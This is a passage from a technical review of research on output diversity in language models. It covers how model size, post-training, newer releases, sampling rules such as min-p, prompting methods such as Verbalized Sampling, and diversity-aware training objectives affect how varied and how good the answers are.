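Liu and colleagues provide data on how answers accumulate, though they compare models at equal numbers of answers instead of equal computation. With 20 answers per prompt, GPT-4o had a coverage of 6.3% and Llama 3.1 8B had 5.2%, measured against an ideal set of 200 answers. With 200 answers, Llama led by 26.1% to 24.8%. They report that model rankings mostly stayed the same as answers accumulated, so such reversals may be uncommon.

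### Size before and after post-training

A large model could be less varied because of its size or because post-training affects it more strongly. Parikh collected 20 one-word answers per prompt from two Olmo models at each training stage. Converting the average entropies to effective numbers of answers gives:

| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| After SFT | 3.7 | 2.5 |
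| After DPO | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| After RL | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The larger base model was slightly more varied than the smaller one, but after supervised fine-tuning the smaller one was more varied. This suggests that larger models lose more variety during post-training, perhaps because they learn the training examples more thoroughly. The evidence is limited because it comes from only one pair of models. The two models also differ slightly in version, and Parikh ran the larger one at reduced numerical precision.

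Other results for base models also give little evidence that size itself reduces diversity. When Wu and Farnia sampled from the full distribution, OLMo 3 7B scored 12% below its training text on diversity, the same gap as for OLMo 1B. The two models have different training data, so the comparison is rough.

Model size has a smaller effect on diversity in longer answers. In Fortier and colleagues' similarity figures, the larger Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models gave slightly more similar answers than the smaller ones after every stage of post-training. By the end of training, the average distance between answers was about 4% lower for the larger model in each family. Gemma 2's drop from 5.66 to 3.03 different answers is therefore probably not typical of all families, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

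A small model can also be very repetitive. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tested models on 120 open-ended prompts, such as "Should I buy a horse?". They grouped each model's answers by embedding and measured the share in the largest group. The median share was 0.38 for the Qwen2.5 3B base model and 0.97 for its instruction-tuned version. It was 1.00 for the instruction-tuned 7B model, though that figure comes from only 20 prompts.

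Post-training therefore made a much larger difference than size, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The paper reports using eight answers per prompt for this comparison, but a median of 0.97 is impossible with eight, so that figure probably comes from the main experiment, which used 64. Ahmed and Elafifi also warn that their method treats answers that share a template as repetitive even if their content differs. This may be why their small models look so much less varied than those tested on NoveltyBench.

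### Newer and older models

A decline in diversity across generations could mean that different models are becoming more alike or that each model is repeating itself more. Patel and colleagues studied the first possibility by dividing more than three years of releases into nine successive periods and comparing answers from different companies' models within each period.

The average distance between answers shrank by 0.014 per period for unusual uses of objects, but by only 0.0017 for Infinity-Chat prompts, where the decline was clearest from 2025 onwards. To keep companies with many models from dominating, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per family in each period, and the trend was downward every time. Each model answered each prompt only once, so this three-year decline does not show whether individual models repeat themselves more.

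Parikh's census found a less consistent trend. It measures in bits how unusual a model's answers are compared with those of all the other models, and each extra bit means the answers are half as common on average. Across 58 models from six major developers, later releases tended to give more common answers (correlation −0.27). When Parikh compared flagships only with flagships and small models only with small models, the correlation weakened to −0.12 and was no longer significant. Answers became more common in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen series. Claude models followed the same trend until Opus 4.5, the most conventional model in the census, but some later ones gave more unusual answers.

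Parikh also reports how often each model's eight answers to a prompt differed, which measures repetition within a model. The table converts these shares to average numbers of different answers, where 1 means that all eight were the same:

| Earlier model | Different answers out of 8 | Later model | Different answers out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.6 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.5 |
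| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.3 | Qwen3.8 2.4T | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 2.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.4 |

The largest drops start from the oldest models. GPT-4 Turbo was already at 1.8, so most of the change in the GPT series happened early. Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows why the two kinds of diversity need separate measures. Its answers were more unusual than those of Sonnet 4.5 (1.98 bits compared with 1.35) but hardly more varied, because it mostly repeats a different set of answers just as reliably.

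The best evidence on repetition in longer answers comes from Qiu and colleagues, who found that newer open-weight models repeat themselves more on most measures. Most developers have therefore not made their models more varied, though the decline in variety has not been steady or universal.

### Errors, training and settings

Incoherent answers can make a weak model look varied, as they did with Llama 3.2 1B. In Parikh's census, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the most unusual answers, and 32% of its answers came from no other model. Parikh checked 22 of these and found 15 valid, including the mineral pectolite. Most of the other seven were in the wrong category, such as "barometer" as a type of weather.

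The amount and kind of post-training can also matter as much as size. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model, but V3-0324 gave eight identical answers to each of 35 of the 96 prompts, while V3.2 did so for 7. A similar difference between a small and a large model could therefore be wrongly attributed to size.

Developers often train small models on a larger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. A small model trained this way might inherit the larger model's narrow range of outputs, which would make size seem less important than it is. The two DeepSeek models both have model-written reasoning in their training history, but the variety of their outputs differs greatly, which suggests that the effect depends on the rest of the training. Testing distillation directly would require training the same small model with and without a larger model's outputs.

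Comparisons of commercial models partly reflect sampling settings that the user cannot change. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should make a model give nearly the same answer every time, 47 of the 105 models showed no clear drop in variety, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5.

Raising the temperature may not help a small model. In Ahmed and Elafifi's test, going from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered Qwen2.5 3B's quality score by 0.81 points out of 10. People who run open models often reduce the precision of the weights to save memory. Guo and colleagues found that storing weights in 4 bits left semantic diversity unchanged but reduced lexical diversity, especially in small models, and syntactic diversity, especially in large ones.

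### Applying the results to current models

The newest models in the NoveltyBench paper date from early 2025, and Shypula and colleagues' size comparison uses Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Parikh's census allows a partial check on more recent families:

| Family | Sizes | Different answers out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 | 30B, 120B, 550B | 2.8, 2.1, 1.7 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B, 120B | 2.6, 1.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27B, 2.4T | 2.1, 1.6 |
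| Qwen3.5 | 9B, 27B, 122B | 1.9, 1.7, 1.8 |
| Granite 4.2 | 8B, 30B | 2.1, 2.2 |

Larger models give less varied answers in the first three families, but size makes little difference in the other two. Errors are unlikely to explain the differences, because one-word answers leave little room for incoherence. The pattern from NoveltyBench still appears in some recent families, but size alone doesn't predict how varied a model's answers will be.

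In Liu and colleagues' test on real requests, two commercial models from early 2026 also gave better but less varied answers than OLMo 2 1B, with slightly lower coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24.2 different answers out of 50, with an average quality of 5.0, and GPT-5.4 gave 27.0, with an average quality of 4.7. The direction of these differences is more likely to hold for later models than the exact figures are.

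Many current models can reason before they answer, which most of the 2024 models could not do. Parikh tested 25 models with reasoning on and off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. The average score was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without. Comparing a small model that answers immediately with a large one that reasons first would therefore mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of size.

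## Raising diversity without losing quality

Choosing a smaller model is an unreliable way to get more varied answers. Researchers have also tried changing the sampling method, the prompt, the model that answers and the way it is trained. Each attempt tests whether the trade-off between diversity and quality is fixed. Adjusting the temperature already trades one for the other, so a method improves the trade-off only if it produces more diverse answers than temperature adjustment does at the same quality.

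### Min-p and the dispute over sampling

Min-p is a sampling rule that removes unlikely tokens, as top-p does, but sets its cut-off relative to the most probable token. With a setting of 0.1, it keeps every token at least a tenth as probable as that one. The cut-off is therefore 9% when the most probable token has a probability of 90%, and 0.5% when it has a probability of 5%. As a result, min-p keeps more low-probability tokens when many words fit than when one clearly does.

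Min-p sampling removes unlikely tokens, which can't add variety by itself. But it may make higher temperatures usable by filtering out the errors they introduce.

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling as a remedy for the Artificial Hivemind. With it, 81% of pairs of responses to the same prompt still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. They concluded that the solution had to come from training.

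Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling rule doesn't show whether other methods work, and that Jiang and colleagues tested no change in training that worked better. They also doubt that min-p raises diversity at all. Schaeffer and others had earlier reanalysed the human ratings that min-p's developers collected. They found that the developers had left out a third of the scores, and that with all the scores included, min-p had no advantage over other samplers in quality, diversity or the balance between them. The developers then ran a second human study, and a reanalysis of it also showed no advantage.

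A comparison by Chen and colleagues on three small models also found no gain from min-p. At a temperature of 0.7, a language model judge rated the diversity of min-p answers at 1.78 out of 5, compared with 1.92 for ordinary sampling, and quality was almost the same. This result doesn't test min-p at the high temperatures it is meant for. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that min-p, top-p and a similar rule can improve the balance between diversity and quality at high temperatures. Min-p may therefore be useful at those temperatures without being better than the alternatives.

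Another sampling method, conformative decoding, uses the base model, whose output is more varied, to guide the instruction-tuned model as it writes. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) report that it typically raises diversity while maintaining or improving quality.

### Asking for a different answer

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of getting eight answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro on NoveltyBench's handwritten prompts. Paraphrasing the prompt each time, or adding a system prompt that asked for unique answers, was only slightly better than repeating the original prompt. In-context regeneration, which keeps the earlier answers in the conversation and asks for a different one, worked much better. With this method, all three models gave about as many different answers as the eight people who answered the same prompts. GPT-4o and Gemini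 2.0 Pro also had higher utility than the people, so the added diversity did not come just from bad answers.

The comparison favours the models, because they could see what to avoid. The people apparently answered separately, and some repeated each other. For example, two of the eight named Maryam Mirzakhani when asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize.

A list in a single response works the same way. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 90% of responses, a thief in 5%, a weaver in 3% and a candle in 2%. Four separate requests have a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of producing only rivers, and they give 1.4 different images on average. A user would need 149 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the candle.

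If the model instead writes four metaphors in one response, each one depends on the text before it. Once the list contains a river, the request for a different metaphor makes a second river unlikely. The other three images then have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the model never repeats an image, the list will contain all four.

Asking a model for a longer list of answers lowers their average quality. Liu and colleagues compared asking for one answer at a time with asking for every possible answer in a single response. Asking for them all at once raised the best model's diversity coverage, which counts different answers weighted by quality, from 18.5% to 23.8%. But the average answer was worse than when answers were requested one at a time, and quality kept falling further down the list.

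### Verbalized Sampling

Verbalized Sampling prompts a model for several answers and their probabilities, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". Zhang and colleagues (not the NoveltyBench group) argue that typicality bias makes a model give the most typical response to each kind of request. If the request is for one joke, that response is a familiar joke, but if it is for a distribution of jokes, the response should resemble the range of jokes in the pretraining data.

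As evidence, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a probability distribution over US states. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities it gave were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining dataset (a KL divergence of 0.12). This is an easy case because there are only 50 possible answers, and it doesn't show that a model can estimate how common different plots are.

For poems, stories and jokes, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers per prompt, five at a time. The mean pairwise distance between embeddings was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests. People also rated the difference between pairs of answers, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

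| Task | Direct request | List without probabilities | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list achieved 93% of the gain, so the probabilities added little. For stories, the list achieved only 6%.

The effect on quality depends on the model. Plain lists and the standard form of Verbalized Sampling lowered the scores from a Claude judge, though less for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro than for their smaller versions. The larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones. Two variants of Verbalized Sampling, one with reasoning before the list and one with several rounds of lists, improved the larger models' quality. But on the three small models that Chen and colleagues tested, Verbalized Sampling lowered quality from 3.72 to 2.35 out of 5, below the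 level of a competent answer.

### Varying the system prompt

A system prompt is an instruction that a model receives before the user's request. SEPO, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, builds a set of ten and picks one at random for each answer. It adds the prompts one at a time:

1. A language model writes and revises candidate prompts.
2. The software discards candidates that lead to answers below a quality threshold.
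3. It measures how much each remaining candidate changes the model's token probabilities compared with the default prompt and each prompt already in the set.
4. It adds the candidate whose smallest difference from any of these is largest.

The third step compares the model's behaviour because two prompts with different wording may lead to the same answers. The table gives average ratings from Gemini 3 Flash over three small models and four collections of tasks:

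| Method | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 3.72 | 1.92 |
| Min-p | 3.75 | 1.78 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 2.35 | 2.38 |
| Asking again with earlier answers in view | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| Ten system prompts, not optimized | 3.50 | 2.95 |
| Ten system prompts chosen by SEPO | 3.30 | 3.43 |

Both sets of system prompts produced better and more diverse responses than Verbalized Sampling or asking again, so the quality lost for a given gain in diversity depends on the method. SEPO's responses were still somewhat lower in quality than those from ordinary sampling. They were also more diverse than responses from the unoptimized prompts, but lower in quality.

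The loss of quality can be very small in a larger model. Chen and colleagues found prompts with Qwen3-1.7B and reused them on Qwen3-32B, where diversity rose by 1.28 points and quality fell by 0.11. These ratings depend on a judge that agreed poorly with other models about diversity, but SEPO also scored higher than ordinary sampling on diversity measures based on embeddings and word sequences.

### Reasoning in another language

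Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, changed the language a model reasons in. They began its reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking" and then added an English phrase to make the final answer English. Each model gave 15 answers to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts. They used the NoveltyBench classifier to count the distinct answers and GPT-4o mini to rate quality out of 100.

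Qwen3-8B gave 4.3 different answers out of 15 when it reasoned in English and 6.2 when it reasoned in Hebrew, while quality fell only from 96.8 to 95.5. Reasoning once in each of 15 languages gave 6.6 different answers. Mixing languages helped less on prompts from Infinity-Chat, where it raised the count from 3.1 to 4.2.

The quality loss was larger for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where reasoning in Hebrew raised the count from 5.7 to 7.4 but lowered quality from 95.8 to 89.2.

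Xu and Zhang also measured how much a model's internal activity in each language differed from its activity in English. Languages with larger differences tended to give more varied answers, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 across the four models. This supports their view that another language leads the model to different ideas, although less fluent reasoning in those languages could also make the answers less predictable.

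### Choosing a model for each prompt

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a router, a small program that predicts which of 18 models will give the best set of answers to a prompt. For each model, they trained a classifier on that model's internal representation of the prompt. The router picks the model whose classifier gives the highest score.

The table shows results for 50 answers per prompt on real user requests from NoveltyBench:

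| Method | Different answers | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always OLMo 2 1B, the best single model | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| Router | 38.1 | 3.6 | 26.3% |
| Best model for every prompt, chosen with hindsight | 38.8 | 4.5 | 33.0% |

The router gave fewer different answers than the best single model, so the gain in coverage came from better answers rather than more variety. It achieved 27% of the improvement that a perfect router would have. It also took two to three times as long per prompt, mainly because it often chose a larger model than OLMo 2 1B.

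On the handwritten prompts, which the router had not seen in training, its advantage was not statistically significant (39.3% compared with 38.6%). Splitting the answers between the router's two highest-ranked models raised coverage to 42.2%, compared with 38.3% for the two best models overall.

### Changing the training objective

Training methods try to change the distribution itself. MARA, from GX-Chen and colleagues, changes the rewards. It adds a bonus to the less common of two equally good answers, which exactly cancels the advantage that the other keeps from the reference model. If z is a common good answer and y a rarer one, the new reward for y is

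r′(y) = r(z) + β · ln(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

In the earlier example of two correct methods with probabilities of 9% and 1%, the bonus for the rare one at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × ln 9 ≈ 0.22. With this bonus, the optimum gives both methods equal probability instead of a 90/10 split.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. However, MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, not of ideas. If there are a hundred good ways to write the river metaphor and ten to write the weaver metaphor, and each text is equally likely, the river metaphor will still appear ten times as often.

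Slocum and colleagues instead split the KL penalty into a part that rewards entropy and a part that keeps answers probable under the reference model. Standard training gives both parts the same weight, β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own, larger weight, α, which has the same effect as the entropy bonus described earlier. The new optimum is the usual one with a temperature of α/β applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. For the three metaphors with slightly different rewards, the usual optimum at β = 0.01 was 99.5% "thief". Raising α to 0.1 changes this to about half "thief", 30% "weaver" and 20% "river".

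Applying temperature to whole answers never makes a worse-scoring text more probable than a better-scoring one. Ordinary temperature can reverse that order, because it flattens the probabilities for each token separately rather than those of the finished texts.

Slocum and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and comparing it with a DPO model, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO sampled at higher temperatures on all nine combinations of measures, and on six it also beat DPO with min-p, top-p and top-k sampling. Quality still fell when α was very high. In a test on school maths, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more of the hardest problems than standard DPO when each model had 128 attempts, but DPO did better on easy and medium problems.

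A reward for diversity should also avoid favoring bad answers that merely look different. Suppose one story has a quality of 0.1 and a diversity of 1.0, and another has a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.2. Adding the scores gives 1.1 for both, so training would not favor the better story. Multiplying them, as the DARLING method does, gives 0.10 and 0.18, so the better story gets the higher reward. A third option is to reward diversity only in answers above a quality threshold.

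### Human ratings of short stories

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, October 2026) used such a threshold. Its method, DivLM, first trains a base model on fiction and then restores part of its ability to follow instructions. In the second phase, reinforcement learning compares ten stories for the same prompt. It rewards an even spread of genres, tones and styles, as well as names that other stories don't use, but only for stories that pass at least two of three quality checks.

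They applied DivLM and two earlier training methods, DQO and DDPO, to Llama 3.1 8B. Three people then rated each set of five stories for 30 prompts. The automatic scores run from 0 to 1 and the human ratings from 1 to 5:

| Model | Automatic quality | Automatic diversity | Embedding distance | Human quality | Human diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.125 | not rated | not rated |
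| DQO | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.135 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| DDPO | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.236 | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DivLM | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.226 | 4.02 | 3.87 |

DivLM scored higher than the original model on both automatic measures. Its automatic diversity score partly reflects what it was trained to optimize, but people also rated its stories as the most diverse.

DDPO had the largest embedding distance and an automatic diversity score close to DivLM's, yet people rated it only slightly above DQO for diversity. Its stories were poor, and only 1.7% were complete. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people hesitate to call a set diverse when its stories are bad. If so, human ratings of diversity partly measure effective diversity.

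The study doesn't prove this explanation. The raters may have cared about plots, while the automatic score counts genres, tones, styles and names. In a direct test, people would rate sets with the same plots but different writing quality.

### A varied list or a varied distribution

Asking a model for a list does not change how it answers the original prompt. If a thousand people each ask for one metaphor about time, most will still get a river. If they each ask for a list instead, the lists may all contain the same four images in the same order.

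When a model lists several answers, software can pick one at random and show only that one, so that different users see different answers. If every list contains the same four images, a river, a thief, a weaver and a candle, each would reach a quarter of users. Verbalized Sampling used a similar method to simulate people deciding whether to donate to charity. At each turn, the software picked one of the model's suggested replies, and the resulting donations were closer to those of real people. Choosing a system prompt or reasoning language at random also makes separate answers more varied, without changing the model's weights.

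Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that changes at inference (when a model is in use) cannot by themselves fix the collapse in diversity. But they switched off the model's reasoning, which is a weak test of prompting because it doesn't involve asking the model for different answers.

In another model, Tulu 3 70B, prompting recovered much of the lost diversity. When asked directly for poems, the model kept only 24% of the base model's embedding distance after DPO, but with Verbalized Sampling it kept 67%. Karouzos and colleagues are right that prompting leaves the model's default distribution narrow, but their conclusion is too strong if it means that users can't get varied answers without new training. None of these prompting experiments used Olmo 3, so we don't know how much diversity prompting would recover in that model.

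### Whether more distance means more ideas

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective one told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Effective rank, a measure of how many directions the embeddings vary in, rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within each model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all models. But the effective number of ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant.

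The most common idea's share of the answers that the labeller could classify fell from 48% to about 35% with the two strongest rewordings. However, the share of answers that the labeller could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those answers may contain new ideas that the count missed, while others may be obscure. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure whether quality changed.

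Training for distance alone can reduce other kinds of variety. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained a version of DivLM with embedding distance as its only diversity reward. Its stories reached a distance of 0.230, slightly above the full method's 0.226, but their automatic diversity score was 0.49, compared with 0.71 for the full method. They also varied less in tone and style than stories from before the reinforcement learning.

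Other results show gains that don't depend on embeddings. For 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state", Verbalized Sampling produced more of the correct answers than direct requests did, and almost all of its answers were still correct. The same researchers used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 maths questions with each method, then fine-tuned small models on them. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% without this training. It fell to 30.6% with questions from direct requests, but rose to 34.3% with questions from plain lists and 36.1% with questions from Verbalized Sampling.
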